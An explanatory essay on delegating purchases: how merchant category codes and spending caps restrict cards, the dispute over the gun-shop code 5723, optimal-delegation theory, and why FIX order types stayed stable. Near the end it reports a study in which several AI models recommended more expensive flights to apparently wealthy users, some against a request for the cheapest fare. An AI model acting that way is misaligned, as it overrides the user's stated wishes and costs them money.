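Visa derived its codes partly from the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), a US government system for sorting businesses by industry. Visa often merged several SIC codes into one to keep the list manageable. It also created codes with no SIC equivalent, mainly for travel companies and direct marketers.

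According to Zmuda, the codes date to the 1970s and were created to set interchange, the fee that the acquirer pays the issuer on each sale. A jewelry store has a higher risk of fraud than a bakery, so its sales carried a higher fee.

The list is still much more detailed for some kinds of business than for others. Many airlines have their own codes, including 3000 for United and, since April 2025, 3169 for Riyadh Air. Furriers and wig shops also have separate codes. Yet a corner café, a food truck and a hotel banquet hall can all have the same restaurant code.

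The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the codes as a standard, ISO 18245, in 2003. According to the foreword of the second edition, ISO's *Retail financial services* (2023), the main change was a new structure that lets a dedicated agency maintain the code values. The standard also contains a procedure for applying to add, change or delete a code.

Visa also has its own procedure for adding codes, which starts when a member bank submits a request form. If Visa approves the new code, it appears in a later edition of the manual. Acquirers then have to find the merchants it fits and reclassify them.

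### Printer paper and a television

The code describes the merchant, not the items bought, so an employee limited to furniture shops could buy the coffee table in the earlier example. A limit of this kind can also block purchases that the company wants. Suppose a company limits a card to office-supply shops, and an employee tries to buy stationery at the nearest large store, which also sells groceries, clothes and electronics. Stationery is a small part of the store's sales, so its code is for general retail and the card would be declined.

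The company can add that code to the card's allow-list or leave it off. Suppose the employee tries to make two purchases at the store, both within the card's spending cap.

| Purchase | Store's code not on the list | Store's code on the list |
|---|---|---|
| $30 of printer paper | Declined, wrongly | Approved |
| $240 television | Declined | Approved, wrongly |

Neither list gives the right answer for both purchases. The two requests contain the same code, so any rule that depends only on the code must treat them alike. A $50 cap on each payment would separate these two purchases, but it would also block a $60 box of paper and allow a $40 video game.

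The problem is smaller at a specialist shop, but it remains. An office-supply store may also sell snacks and headphones, and the issuer will approve those purchases too.

### Miscoded merchants

The example assumes that the store's code is right. Visa requires acquirers to assign the correct code and can order corrections, but the issuer receives only the code and normally cannot check it during a payment.

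Existing merchant category codes may not fit a new kind of business. Charging stations for electric vehicles had no code at first, and some acquirers classified them as utilities, under 4900. If a delivery company's cards allowed only fuel pumps, drivers of electric vans couldn't have paid at those stations. Allowing 4900 as well would have let them charge their vans, but also pay a household electricity bill.

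The networks eventually introduced code 5552 for vehicle charging, but Zmuda describes its use as still patchy. The acquirer often has to change its own records and then update the payment terminal, sometimes in a parking lot. The station's owner gains nothing from this work, which benefits the companies whose drivers charge there.

Zmuda doesn't estimate how often merchants have the wrong code or how often this causes a wrong decline. Companies can collect some of this evidence themselves by logging the code and decision for every authorization, as Zmuda recommends. Wrong declines are easier to find in such a log than wrong approvals, because a driver who can't charge a van will call the office, but nobody is likely to call about a payment that the issuer should have declined.

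### Sellers behind a marketplace or wallet

A correct code can still hide the business that supplies the goods. Visa's manual describes a fictitious online marketplace for sheep farmers, where several hundred retailers sell. A customer can buy from more than one of them in a single payment. The marketplace handles the money, so its own code and name go into the request. The marketplace may add the retailer's name but doesn't have to.

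A marketplace that sells many kinds of goods can use 5262, a general code for marketplaces. If a company allows that code, employees can use its card for nearly anything on such a site. Otherwise, they can't use it there even to buy paper.

Digital wallets can hide even more from the issuer. When an employee uses a card to load money into certain wallets, the request lists the wallet operator as the merchant. The issuer sees that money went into the wallet but may not learn where the employee spends it.

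The rules are stricter for payment facilitators, companies that accept card payments on behalf of small merchants. A facilitator must evaluate each merchant's business and assign the code that fits it. If the facilitator does this properly, the issuer should see a florist's code when a florist takes a payment through the facilitator.

### One code with several uses

Merchant category codes have uses beyond restricting employees' cards. Visa and its member banks use them for tracking, reporting and risk management. PYMNTS's *California Institutes New Credit Card Code for Gun Sellers* lists transaction fees, tax reporting and the study of purchasing behavior as other uses. Issuers also use the codes for rewards, such as extra cash back at restaurants.

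This sharing helps keep the codes in use. Acquirers have to assign them anyway, so a company that wants to restrict a card gets a ready-made classification of merchants at no extra cost. Sharing also helps keep the codes coarse. A company might like separate codes for shops that sell office chairs and those that sell sofas, but a bank that sets fees by fraud risk may have no use for the distinction. Splitting a code also creates work for acquirers and for anyone with an existing list or fee table.

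The codes are more exact where the networks have a strong interest of their own. An ordinary online shop can use one code for everything it sells, but an online merchant that takes bets generally has to use 7995 for all its sales, even if gambling is a small part of them. The same code applies when someone buys cryptocurrency through an intermediary to load a gambling wallet, because Visa treats the payment as an attempt to gamble. Visa has written special rules to stop gambling merchants from appearing under other codes, so a block on casinos is likely to work better than an allow-list for office supplies.

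### Why the issuer rarely sees the items

An itemized list would let an issuer distinguish paper from a television. Some card payments include one, but Zmuda describes this data as supplemental and inconsistently supported. An issuer that declined every payment without a list would block many legitimate purchases.

Even when the list arrives in time, a computer has to interpret it within seconds. One shop might describe a product as "printer ink" and another might give only a model number. The issuer would need something like a category code for products, and shops would have to use it consistently.

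Most companies can instead ask employees for receipts, which show the items but arrive after the issuer has approved the payment. A company can check the purchase beforehand if it already knows what the delegate is supposed to buy. The delivery platforms described earlier do this when they compare a courier's payment with the customer's grocery order. However, they compare only the total, so a courier could swap some of the groceries for other goods of the same price.

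Direct transfers between bank accounts don't use MCCs. ISO 20022, a newer message standard for these transfers, has a field for the payment's purpose, with values such as ENRG for energy and SALA for salary. Zmuda presents this as a move from classifying merchants to classifying intent. A purpose code would help with electric vans because it could identify a charging payment whatever the station's merchant category. But a bank can verify only that the field contains ENRG, not that the money paid for electricity. If the delegate fills in the field, the company relies on the delegate's own description.

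### The dispute over a code for gun shops

Most changes to the list attract little attention. The exception is 5723, a code for firearms retailers. ISO approved it on September 9, 2022, according to New York's law on the subject (New York State Senate, *Merchant category-codes*). American gun shops had previously used codes for sporting goods or miscellaneous retail. Representative Riley Moore of West Virginia, who opposes the new code, told the House in July 2026 that Amalgamated Bank had lobbied ISO to create it. The full debate is in the Congressional Record for July 14.

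Banks already report suspicious payments to the authorities, and supporters of a gun-shop code say it would help banks notice when someone is preparing for a mass shooting or trafficking guns. Representative Maxine Waters cited the man who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Shortly before the attack, he had opened six new card accounts in eight months and spent more than $26,000 on guns, ammunition and other items. He had usually spent $1,500 a month on his one earlier card.

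Waters acknowledged that nobody knows whether the code would have prompted a report. A bank that could see enough of the accounts could have noticed the jump in spending without it. The code would also have shown that much of the money went to gun shops, which might have made a bank take the jump more seriously.

Opponents fear that the code will become a register of gun owners. The firearm industry's trade association, NSSF, argues in its *Factsheet 2A Protection Act* that politicians would next demand to know what each customer bought, and that banks might close the accounts of people who had done nothing illegal. Representative Jim Jordan said that an FBI email to Bank of America in January 2021 requested records of card purchases in Washington on certain dates, along with the same customers' past weapons purchases. If so, the worry about official requests is reasonable. But the email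 came before the code existed, so banning the code wouldn't prevent such requests, though it could make gun purchases harder to identify.

Both sides have to account for how little the code reveals about a purchase. Fortune (2024) reported that the code can't distinguish a rifle from a storage safe or hunting clothes. A bank that flags large payments at gun shops will therefore flag some people who bought safes. The code also misses guns bought at stores that mostly sell other things. Representative Maxwell Frost, who supports the code, pointed out that pharmacies, liquor stores and casinos have codes too, and that Congress wasn't proposing to ban those.

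### Required in three states and forbidden in about 20

ISO's approval didn't put the code into use. By 2023 Visa and Mastercard had stopped talking about it publicly, according to Payments Dive, while Texas, Florida and five other states passed laws against it.

A California law that took effect in July 2024 then required card networks to make the code available and gave acquirers until May 1, 2025 to assign it. ABC News' *Should gun store sales get special credit card tracking?* reported that Visa added the code to its manual to comply. Colorado and New York passed similar laws. In New York, a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 529-A*.

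NSSF counted 20 states with bans after Arkansas passed one in April 2025, according to The Shooting Wire's *Behind State-Level Momentum, Federal Anti-Credit Card Tracking Code Legislation Moves Forward* (2025). Moore gave the same number in July 2026. *What Expanding Merchant Code Regs Mean For Processors* (Bisanz and Taft, 2025) also mentions a South Dakota law, which may or may not be among the 20.

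Arkansas prohibits card networks from giving gun shops a distinct code and prohibits merchants from using code 5723, according to Orrick's *Arkansas enacts financial privacy law related to firearms* (2025). Utah goes further and forbids financial companies to classify gun shops separately from general or sporting goods retailers in any other way, according to the text quoted in the Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Merchant Category Codes & Firearm Purchases*. State attorneys general typically enforce such bans by asking a court to stop a company from using the code.

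Similar gun stores can now receive different merchant codes depending on their state. Bank of America's *MCC 5723 Guns and Ammunition* (2025) tells merchants to use 5723 only in states that require it.

| Store | Does it use 5723? |
|---|---|
| California store that sells mostly guns | Yes |
| California store that sells mostly tents, with a gun counter | No |
| New York store that sells mostly tents, and some ammunition | Yes |
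| Texas store that sells mostly guns | No |

A company that blocks 5723 on its employees' cards therefore stops payments at some gun shops in three states and has little effect elsewhere. To cover Texas, it would have to block sporting goods stores as well. If a company had already blocked sporting goods stores to keep employees from buying guns, that block stops covering a California gun shop when the shop moves to 5723.

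Congress may make the rules uniform. On July 14, 2026, the House voted 221 to 201 for the Protecting Privacy in Purchases Act, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 14, 2026* (2026). The bill would bar card networks from requiring a code specific to gun shops and bar acquirers from assigning one. It would also override state laws on these codes, including those in California, Colorado and New York. The US attorney general could sue a company that didn't correct a violation within 30 days of written notice.

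That summer, John Boch, who runs the gun-rights group Guns Save Life and supports the bill, said it wouldn't get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate (Barker, 2026, *Supporters say House action protects gun-owner privacy*). If it did become law, gun shops in the three states would go back to broader codes, and a block on 5723 would no longer stop payments to them.

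## When a simple cap is the best way to delegate

Spending caps and merchant codes both block some purchases a company wants and allow some it doesn't. Even so, economists have proved that under certain conditions a plain cap does at least as well as any other set of permitted amounts, including one made up of several separate price ranges.

The proof belongs to a theory of delegation that Bengt Holmström began in 1977. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, describe the problem it addresses. A principal relies on a delegate who knows more about the situation but has a bias, meaning that they prefer a different action than the principal does. The principal can't correct the bias with payments, such as a bonus for every dollar an employee saves, because the law or social norms may rule them out. The principal can only choose a set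 of permitted actions, from which the delegate picks a favorite. A larger set lets the delegate use more of what they know, but also lets them stray further from what the principal wants.

### Deriving the cap

Suppose an employee is buying equipment for a project. As far as the owner knows, the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The employee knows the right amount, but likes expensive equipment and always wants to spend $200 more.

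To simplify the algebra, let 1 stand for $1,000. Let s be the right amount to spend, which economists call the state. The employee spends y and has a bias of b = 0.2, so their preferred amount is s + b. The owner's loss is (y − s)², so overspending is as bad as underspending by the same amount, and a $200 error is four times as bad as a $100 error.

With no cap, the employee always overspends by b, so the loss is b² = 0.040. Ordering the employee to spend exactly $500 removes the bias, but it also removes the benefit of the employee's knowledge. The average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, so the owner would do better to set no cap.

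Now suppose the owner sets a cap, c. There are two possibilities:

- If s is at most c − b, the employee's preferred amount is within the cap. The employee spends s + b and the loss is b².
- If s is more than c − b, the employee spends c and the loss is (c − s)².

The first case has probability c − b. Averaging the loss over all states gives:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The second term is the integral of (c − s)² from c − b to 1. As the cap rises, L changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is between 1 − b and 1, so the loss is lowest at c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 0.8, or $800.

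You can also find this cap without calculus. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general rule that the best cap is the action the principal would choose knowing only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind. An $800 cap binds the employee only when the right amount is between $600 and $1,000, and the average of those amounts is $800.

In 60% of cases the employee overspends by $200, which adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the expected loss. In the other 40% the employee spends $800, which is off by up to $200 in either direction. The average squared error in those cases is 0.04/3, or about 0.0133, which adds another 0.0053. The total is about 0.029.

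| Rule | Expected loss | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Spend exactly $500 | 0.083 | $289 |
| Cap of $600 | 0.040 | $200 |
| Cap of $800 | 0.029 | $171 |
| Cap of $1,000 | 0.035 | $186 |
| No cap | 0.040 | $200 |

The $800 cap serves the owner better than a $1,000 cap, even though the project could need as much as $1,000. When it does need that much, the owner and the employee would both prefer to spend more than $800. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the principal should keep the restriction anyway, because a delegate who could take higher actions would take them too often. For example, with a $1,000 cap, an employee who needed only $700 of equipment would spend $900.

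The best cap falls as the bias grows. It is $600 for an employee who wants to overspend by $400. Once the bias reaches $500, the owner should fix the amount at $500, according to the general solution that *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) credits to Melumad and Shibano.

### When an interval is best

The calculation above compares caps only with other caps, a fixed amount and full discretion. The theory's stronger result is that, in this standard case, an interval (a continuous range of permitted actions) is better than any other kind of permitted set. A cap is an interval with no effective lower limit.

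To see why, suppose the owner keeps the cap but forbids amounts between $400 and $600. An employee who wanted to spend $450 will now spend $400, and one who wanted $550 will spend $600. These changes cancel out, so the average overspend in the affected cases is still $200, but individual overspends now range from $100 to $300. Because larger overspends count disproportionately, the average loss in these cases rises from 0.040 to about 0.043.

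The changes cancel out only because all states are equally likely. If cheap projects were much more common than expensive ones, the gap would push more purchases down than up, and might be worthwhile. For a constant bias and squared losses, Ball and Gao's condition for an interval to be best is:

f′(s) / f(s) > −1/b

Here f(s) is the density, or how common each state is, and f′(s) is its slope. The density can rise, or fall at a proportional rate of less than 1/b. With a $200 bias, a cap would still be best even if projects became almost 5% rarer for every extra $10 they need. With a smaller bias, the density can fall faster. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) likewise found that an interval is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

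Amador and Bagwell extended the conditions beyond squared losses. They also considered rules that permit exceptional actions only after a wasteful procedure, such as pointless paperwork. In the equipment example, their result implies that adding such a procedure would not improve on the plain cap. Paperwork that shows the owner why a project needs $1,000 is different because it gives the owner new information.

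### When a gap is better

Now suppose the employee needs a computer. The right choice is equally likely to be a $500 laptop or a $1,500 workstation, and the employee again wants to spend $200 too much. The best cap is $1,500, but under that cap an employee who needs only the laptop will buy a $700 model.

The owner can get the right purchase every time by permitting only two prices, $500 and $1,500. An employee who needs the laptop would like to spend $700, but will choose $500 because it is closer to $700 than $1,500 is. An employee who needs the workstation will choose $1,500. Anesi and Seidmann prove that this works when there are two states and the bias is at most half the distance between them. Many companies offer employees a short list of approved computers, which can work in the same way.

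A gap can also be useful when the delegate has to do some work to learn what the situation requires. If employees can always choose a $1,000 computer, they may not bother to find out what the job needs. Forbidding that middle option makes a wrong guess worse for them. Ball and Gao show that when the bias is small enough, the best permitted set has both a cap and a gap around the action the delegate would choose without investigating.

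Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied biases that change with the state. According to Ball and Gao's summary, an interval is still best if the bias doesn't change much, but if the bias is sensitive enough to the state, the principal should permit just two actions.

### If the principal doesn't know the odds

An owner entering a new line of business may not know which states are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that minimize the expected loss in the worst state. It finds that if the bias is no more than half the range of states, no fixed permitted set can guarantee a loss below b². The $800 cap guarantees a loss of no more than b², since its error never exceeds $200, so it is a reasonable choice even for an owner who doubts that all amounts are equally likely.

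The principal can do better by randomizing. In the best rule that He and colleagues found, a low default action is always available, the actions just above it are always forbidden, and a lottery determines which higher actions the delegate may choose. With a bias of 0.5, this reduces the worst-case loss from 0.250 to about 0.166. With the employee's bias of 0.2, their formula gives a reduction from 0.0400 to only 0.0393, which hardly seems to justify a lottery.

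### Caps in practice

Companies often let division managers approve investments up to a certain size and leave larger ones to their superiors. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) connects these thresholds to "empire building", managers' tendency to invest more than the owners would like. This bias is well known and has a clear direction, as the model requires. The paper finds that when the bias is small, a threshold is best under almost all common distributions of the state, meaning the conditions that determine the right decision.

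Amador and Bagwell apply the theory to the World Trade Organization, whose members agree on maximum tariffs instead of exact ones. A government knows how much pressure its industries are applying, but its trading partners don't. In the model, the government charges the maximum when the pressure is high and less when it is low. Many governments do charge less than their maximum, which fits the theory but doesn't prove that negotiators chose caps for this reason.

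In the model, 40% of purchases cost exactly $800 under the $800 cap. Half of these are too expensive and half are too cheap, and no other cap would produce a lower expected loss. Clustering at a limit, such as Carril found in federal contracts, therefore doesn't by itself show that the limit is in the wrong place.

A cap on total spending can help even when the employee's bias is too large for caps on single payments to be useful. Suppose an employee must make two unrelated purchases, each with a right amount between $0 and $1,000, and wants to spend $500 too much on both. If the owner fixes each purchase at $500, the combined expected loss is about 0.167. If the owner instead caps the total at $1,000, the employee will spend it all but, wanting the same extra amount for each purchase, will divide the money as the owner would. This halves the expected loss to 0.083. *Optimal Delegation in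 a Multidimensional World* shows that linking decisions remains valuable however large the bias is.

*Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) studies a manager who finds new projects over time and a headquarters that can audit each one at a cost. Under certain conditions, headquarters should give the manager a spending account that grows over time and a limit on the size of each project they can approve. This resembles a card with a running budget and a cap on each payment.

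### Where the model stops

The principal needs to know whether the delegate is biased toward spending too much or too little. If the employee preferred to spend $200 less than the owner wanted, the $800 cap would never bind and the loss would stay at 0.040. The owner would need a minimum of $200 instead.

An AI agent may spend too much for some users and too little for others. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 AI models the same travel requests and the same list of flights, but varied the personal information about the user. Compared with when the models knew nothing about the user, the recommended flights cost $85 more on average for wealthy users and $51 less for low-income users. This gap isn't necessarily harmful, since some wealthy travelers may want a better seat. But some models still favored expensive flights for wealthy users who had asked for the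 cheapest one. A cap can limit that overspending, but it can't help a user whose agent chooses a flight too cheap to suit them.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticizes classic delegation models for assuming that the principal knows the delegate's bias, which it considers unrealistic for AI systems. The objection is weaker when the direction of the bias is clear. For example, He and colleagues show that their randomized rule still gives the best guarantee if the principal knows only the maximum size of an upward bias.

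The standard model also assumes that the delegate understands the task. A delegate who misunderstands it may spend the right amount on the wrong thing, like the employee who bought a $240 coffee table instead of a chair. The model treats an action as a single number, the amount spent, so it can't represent this mistake, and no cap on that amount would correct it.

Other delegates understand the task but want the same thing whatever the circumstances. A salesperson on commission, for example, might always recommend the most expensive product. Hu and Lei (2022) point out in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* that the principal learns nothing by letting such a delegate choose within an interval, because the delegate will make the same choice every time. They study an alternative in which the delegate makes a proposal and the principal either accepts it or keeps the status quo.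 Robinhood's option to approve each of an agent's trades works similarly.

Finally, the model assumes that the delegate can't disguise an action, for instance by splitting a purchase or by buying a television under a general retail code.

### Contingencies nobody listed

In the model, the principal leaves some choices to the delegate because only the delegate can see the state. The theory of incomplete contracts adds another reason, that nobody can list everything that might happen. The owner in the equipment example at least knows that the right amount is between $0 and $1,000. An owner who sends someone to buy a chair may not have considered that the shop might sell chairs only in pairs, or that a neighboring office might be giving them away.

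Even a list of foreseeable circumstances soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and the owner would have to decide what the employee should do in each. The card issuer couldn't enforce most of those instructions.

A cap works even in situations the owner didn't foresee, because the issuer needs only the amount to apply it. But someone still has to choose among the permitted purchases. Legal duties such as best execution guide a human broker's choice. Priyanshu and colleagues tested AI agents that had to choose when a user wrote only that they had a meeting in Chicago, without mentioning a price or class of seat. Of the 13 models, 8 systematically recommended more expensive options to users who seemed wealthy.

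## Why the two vocabularies became stable

Many firms give instructions in the same few terms, and the fact that a cap may suit one owner and one employee doesn't explain why. Trading has a better record than card controls of how such terms change. Many investors, brokers and exchanges send orders in FIX (Financial Information eXchange), a common messaging language that dates from 1992, and anyone can compare its published versions.

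### What has changed in FIX

Each FIX order has a field for the order type, which holds a one-character code. Market is 1, limit is 2, stop is 3 and stop-limit is 4. According to the FIX Trading Community, which maintains the language, all four date from version 2.7. They still have the same codes. Version 5.0 listed 24 order types, 7 of them phased out. The organization's latest list has 26, including the same 7, which leaves 19 current types.

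The two newest types are stops that trigger on a quotation instead of a trade. The update that introduced them also added the trade trigger to the descriptions of the ordinary stop and stop-limit, so brokers that use different prices to trigger stops now have different codes.

A code can stay current after it stops being useful. Of the 11 order types in version 2.7, 7 remain current, but 3 of those are for odd lots, the small orders that specialist dealers once handled separately. A glossary published by OnixS describes one of them, the "on basis" order, as trading at a price that odd-lot dealers agree on when a stock has had no full-sized trade all session and its closing quotes are at least two points apart.

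The order types a large exchange accepts today are a better sign of use. Cboe's *New Order Single Message Fields* lists only five: market, limit, stop, stop-limit and pegged (an order whose price follows a moving reference, such as the best bid). "On basis" is as old as the first four, so age alone can't explain why those four survived in practice.

Most of FIX's growth has been in other fields.

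| Codes in current use | FIX 4.3 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Order types | 17 | 19 |
| Times in force | 8 | 13 |
| Handling instructions | 35 | 62 |

Handling instructions tell the recipient how to treat an order, and a sender can attach several to the same order. The latest list, in OnixS's copy, uses every digit and every upper- and lower-case letter as codes. The new time-in-force options include "good for this month" and limiting an order to an auction.

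### How "market on close" became two instructions

Early versions of FIX had three order types for trading at the end of the day: market on close, limit on close and plain "on close". OnixS's *Appendix 6-E* shows that version 4.3 replaced them with a time in force called "at the close", which a sender combines with an ordinary market or limit order. FIX also replaced three codes for currency trades with an ordinary order type plus a field that identifies the product as currency.

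FIX inherited the old arrangement from CMS, the format that brokers used to send orders to the New York Stock Exchange. CMS was inconsistent, treating the opening of the market as a time in force but the close as part of the order type. Prewett, in *OnClose OrdType confusion*, asked other FIX users what a plain "on close" order was. Ryan Pierce, then technical director of the organisation behind FIX, replied that FIX had begun as an experiment between the fund manager Fidelity and the broker Salomon, and that its designers had borrowed heavily from CMS.

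Pierce found that the FIX 4.1 glossary reserved "on close" for odd lots and a special trading session at the closing price. He suspected that most firms using the code meant something else. FIX eventually mapped "on close" and "market on close" to the same pair of codes.

Separate fields let a short list of terms express many instructions. If every pairing of the 19 order types and 13 times in force had its own code, FIX would need 247 codes. With two fields it needs 32, although some of the combinations make no sense. A firm that needs a new expiry rule can add one without changing the definition of a limit order. *Modularity in Contracts* similarly compares standard contract clauses to the modules of a computer program.

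FIX is only partly modular. It still has single codes for some combined instructions, such as the stop-limit order, which combines a trigger with a limit price, and the Japanese "funari" order, a limit order whose unfilled part becomes a market order at the close. FIX Trading Community's *FIX Application Layer* (2019) has separate blocks of fields for triggers, pegging and discretion, so a designer starting afresh might not need special codes for stops.

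Changing an established code takes a lot of work, which discourages such tidying. According to OnixS's *Appendix 6-F*, software must support both the old approach and the new one while FIX phases a feature out. FIX also avoids giving old codes new meanings. The FIX Trading Community's list for version 4.4 omits the six retired close and currency codes, but version 5.0 lists them again as no longer used, and newer order types have new letters. Knight Capital, by contrast, reused an old marker in its router, with the results described earlier.

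### Exchanges invent their own order types

Exchanges have been much less restrained. In 2014 the New York Stock Exchange had well over 50 order types, and possibly 100, according to McCrank (2014) of Reuters. Its owner was retiring 15, which an executive there called "a very small step". That June, SEC chair Mary Jo White asked the stock exchanges to review their order types and clarify how they worked, according to a later SEC notice. Later that month, NYSE Arca filed a proposal to eliminate several of its own (Federal Register, 2014).

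Many of the special types arose from market regulation and exchange fees. The SEC's *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015) describes one. A 2005 rule required exchanges to stop their members from displaying an offer to buy at the same price as another venue's best offer to sell. Direct Edge, which ran EDGA and EDGX, handled such orders by "price sliding", displaying them at a slightly worse price until the market moved.

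In late 2008 a high-frequency trading firm asked Direct Edge for an order type that would keep its place in the queue. The firm made money from small price differences and from the rebates that venues pay for waiting orders, so it needed to be near the front. It said that with the change it would probably send 12–15 million orders a day, up from 4–5 million. Direct Edge introduced the order type, called Hide Not Slide, in May 2009.

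Suppose the best bid is $7.99, another exchange is displaying an offer to sell at $8.00, and a trader wants to buy at $8.00 on Direct Edge.

| | Ordinary price sliding | Hide Not Slide, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Price that others see | $7.99 | $7.99 |
| Highest price at which it can trade | $7.99 | $8.00 |
| If the other exchange's offer rises to $8.01 | Moves to $8.00 with a new time stamp, behind earlier orders at that price | Appears at $8.00 and keeps its original place |

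A trader who used ordinary sliding could therefore lose a place in the queue to someone whose order had been hidden at $8.00.

The platforms became exchanges in July 2010. By then EDGX had changed Hide Not Slide to rank the hidden order at the midpoint, $7.995 in this example, with discretion to trade up to $8.00. Direct Edge explained this to some firms but not to all its members. Its public technical specifications still gave the old ranking for EDGX. The rules the two exchanges had filed with the SEC described a single price-sliding process, but there were three.

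The exchanges agreed to pay $14 million in January 2015 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The penalty was the SEC's largest against a national securities exchange, and the case was its first to focus mainly on order types (SEC, 2015). The SEC found that the exchanges had failed to describe the order types properly and to follow their filed rules. It didn't find that Hide Not Slide was itself illegal, and it approved corrected rules in late 2014.

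The special types did not last. EDGA dropped one of the three, Single Re-Price, in November 2014, according to an SEC document. EDGX then moved to replace Hide Not Slide with a new instruction, according to a 2015 Federal Register notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*. Such orders are still hard to describe. In a 2026 notice reproduced by Bureauify, EDGA proposed to describe "more accurately" the prices at which its hidden orders rest and trade.

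Only the basic order terms were stable, while exchanges added and removed complicated variations around them. In Direct Edge's messages, Hide Not Slide was a handling instruction with the code "h", not an order type. In the latest standard list, the same code means the exchange may not route the order elsewhere.

### Why strangers prefer few forms

Property law also has a short list of standard forms. In land, the basic ones include outright ownership, ownership for life and leases. People can write almost any contract they like but can create only a few kinds of property right. Merrill and Smith, in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property*, attribute this limit to the burden that an unusual right places on people outside the deal.

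They imagine 100 people who own watches. One owner sells someone else the right to use a watch on Mondays. If the law treats this as a property right, it binds anyone who later buys the watch. Once people learn that one of the 100 watches has this restriction, buyers of the other 99 must check for it too. Suppose the Monday deal makes its two parties $50 better off and each check costs $1. The parties will go ahead, even though buyers of the other watches will spend $99 checking.

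Later buyers of the Monday watch will pay less for it, so the original owner can take the cost to them into account. Only the cost to people buying other watches falls outside the deal.

The same distinction helps explain which trading instructions need standard forms. A customer and a broker can agree on any private strategy, much as in a contract, but an order in an exchange's book affects strangers, who need to know whether another order can jump ahead of theirs. Direct Edge and its high-frequency customer both stood to gain from Hide Not Slide, while some of the work of figuring out what it did fell to other traders. The theory explains both the pressure to invent special orders and the case for restricting them.

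A list that is too short also creates what Merrill and Smith call frustration costs, because people can't do what they want. Combining standard forms can reduce these costs. In an 1893 Massachusetts case, the court refused to recognise a gift of land to a woman "and her heirs on her father's side" as a new kind of inheritance. A gift to her for life, then to those heirs, would have had much the same effect using two recognised forms. FIX likewise replaced "market on close" with a combination of standard terms.

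In *Property as Modularity*, Merrill later called this emphasis on modules an advance on the simpler theory of standardization. The list of property forms is not completely closed. In *The Numerus Clausus Principle*, Chang and Smith (2015) note that courts in several jurisdictions have let local customs create new forms.

The theory doesn't specify which terms should be on a short list. Five features of order types and card controls might explain which terms are, and each explanation implies what evidence would count against it.

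### Terms a machine can observe

A computer can read price, quantity, time, payment amount and merchant code. Instructions that call for judgment have not become as standard, which suggests that being machine-readable helped these terms become standard.

FIX also has a field for trading strategies, which allows a direct comparison. The FIX Trading Community lists only three standard values for it, all from version 4.4. These stand for aiming for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), taking a certain share of the market's volume, and minimizing the effect on the price. Codes from 1000 up mean whatever the two firms using them agree on. The FIX Trading Community originally provided a text field for the details of a strategy, with its usage "to be agreed between counterparties".

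VWAP is easy to calculate. If 100 shares trade at $10 and 300 at $11, it is $4,300 divided by 400, or $10.75. But the name doesn't specify how the broker should achieve that price. Saxo's *Algo Order FIX Tags* combines the standard VWAP code with a maximum participation rate, and lists Saxo's own tags for algorithmic orders. A version from the broker Jefferies, available through Interactive Brokers, has 12 settings, including start and end times, a trigger price and a minimum fill size. Customers can therefore ask two brokers for "VWAP" and give them quite different instructions.

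Some instructions have kept their names even though no computer can check how well the delegate carries them out. "Not held," for example, has been a handling instruction since at least FIX 4.3. Its code records that the customer granted the broker discretion, which a computer can store and pass on.

A computer can automatically enforce a term whose conditions it can observe, but the term may still be too complicated or too narrowly useful to last. An exchange's computer could execute every step of Hide Not Slide, an order type that lasted only about six years.

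### One enforcement point

An issuer can enforce a monthly cap because it sees every authorization on the card. This explanation for the stability would be weaker if instructions also remained stable where no system saw every transaction.

American stocks trade on many venues, and an investor can use several brokers. No single system sees all of that investor's trades, yet a limit order means the same thing everywhere. The price condition works across venues and brokers because a computer can check it on each trade separately. The quantity condition is less reliable. An investor who sends the same order to buy 1,000 shares to two brokers may end up with 2,000, even though each broker followed its instructions. Spending caps on separate cards add up in the same way.

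A single system therefore needs to track every transaction under a particular instruction, but not everything the principal does. Knight Capital's router failed to meet even this requirement because it did not keep an accurate count of the shares it had bought. Knight lost a large sum, but the meaning of "limit order" didn't change, so an enforcement point seems to matter more for ensuring that instructions are followed than for keeping their meanings stable.

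### The need for shared words

An order may pass through several firms before it trades, and they all need to interpret it the same way. A card authorization passes from the merchant's bank to the issuer with a category code that both can read. If interoperability helped make the vocabularies stable, terms that pass between companies should be more uniform than terms used only within one company.

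The category codes used in card controls are in an international standard. Spending caps are settings that a company gives its own issuer, so each issuer can define its own, and the options at Airwallex and Stripe differ. Issuers share no code for caps, but the idea of a cap is the same everywhere because it is so simple.

Shared use can also preserve terms that few people would choose today. *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) analyzes two effects that can cause this. With a learning externality, earlier users make a term more valuable to later ones, for instance because lawyers already know how it works. With a network externality, a term becomes more valuable as more people use it. Either can lead a firm to keep the usual wording when a different term would suit it better.

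*The Strategy of Boilerplate* mentions an example from Kahan and Klausner's work on corporate bonds. A standard remedy lets bondholders sell their bonds back to the company at face value after certain events, such as a takeover. This right doesn't help holders whose bonds are worth more than face value, even if the takeover has hurt them.

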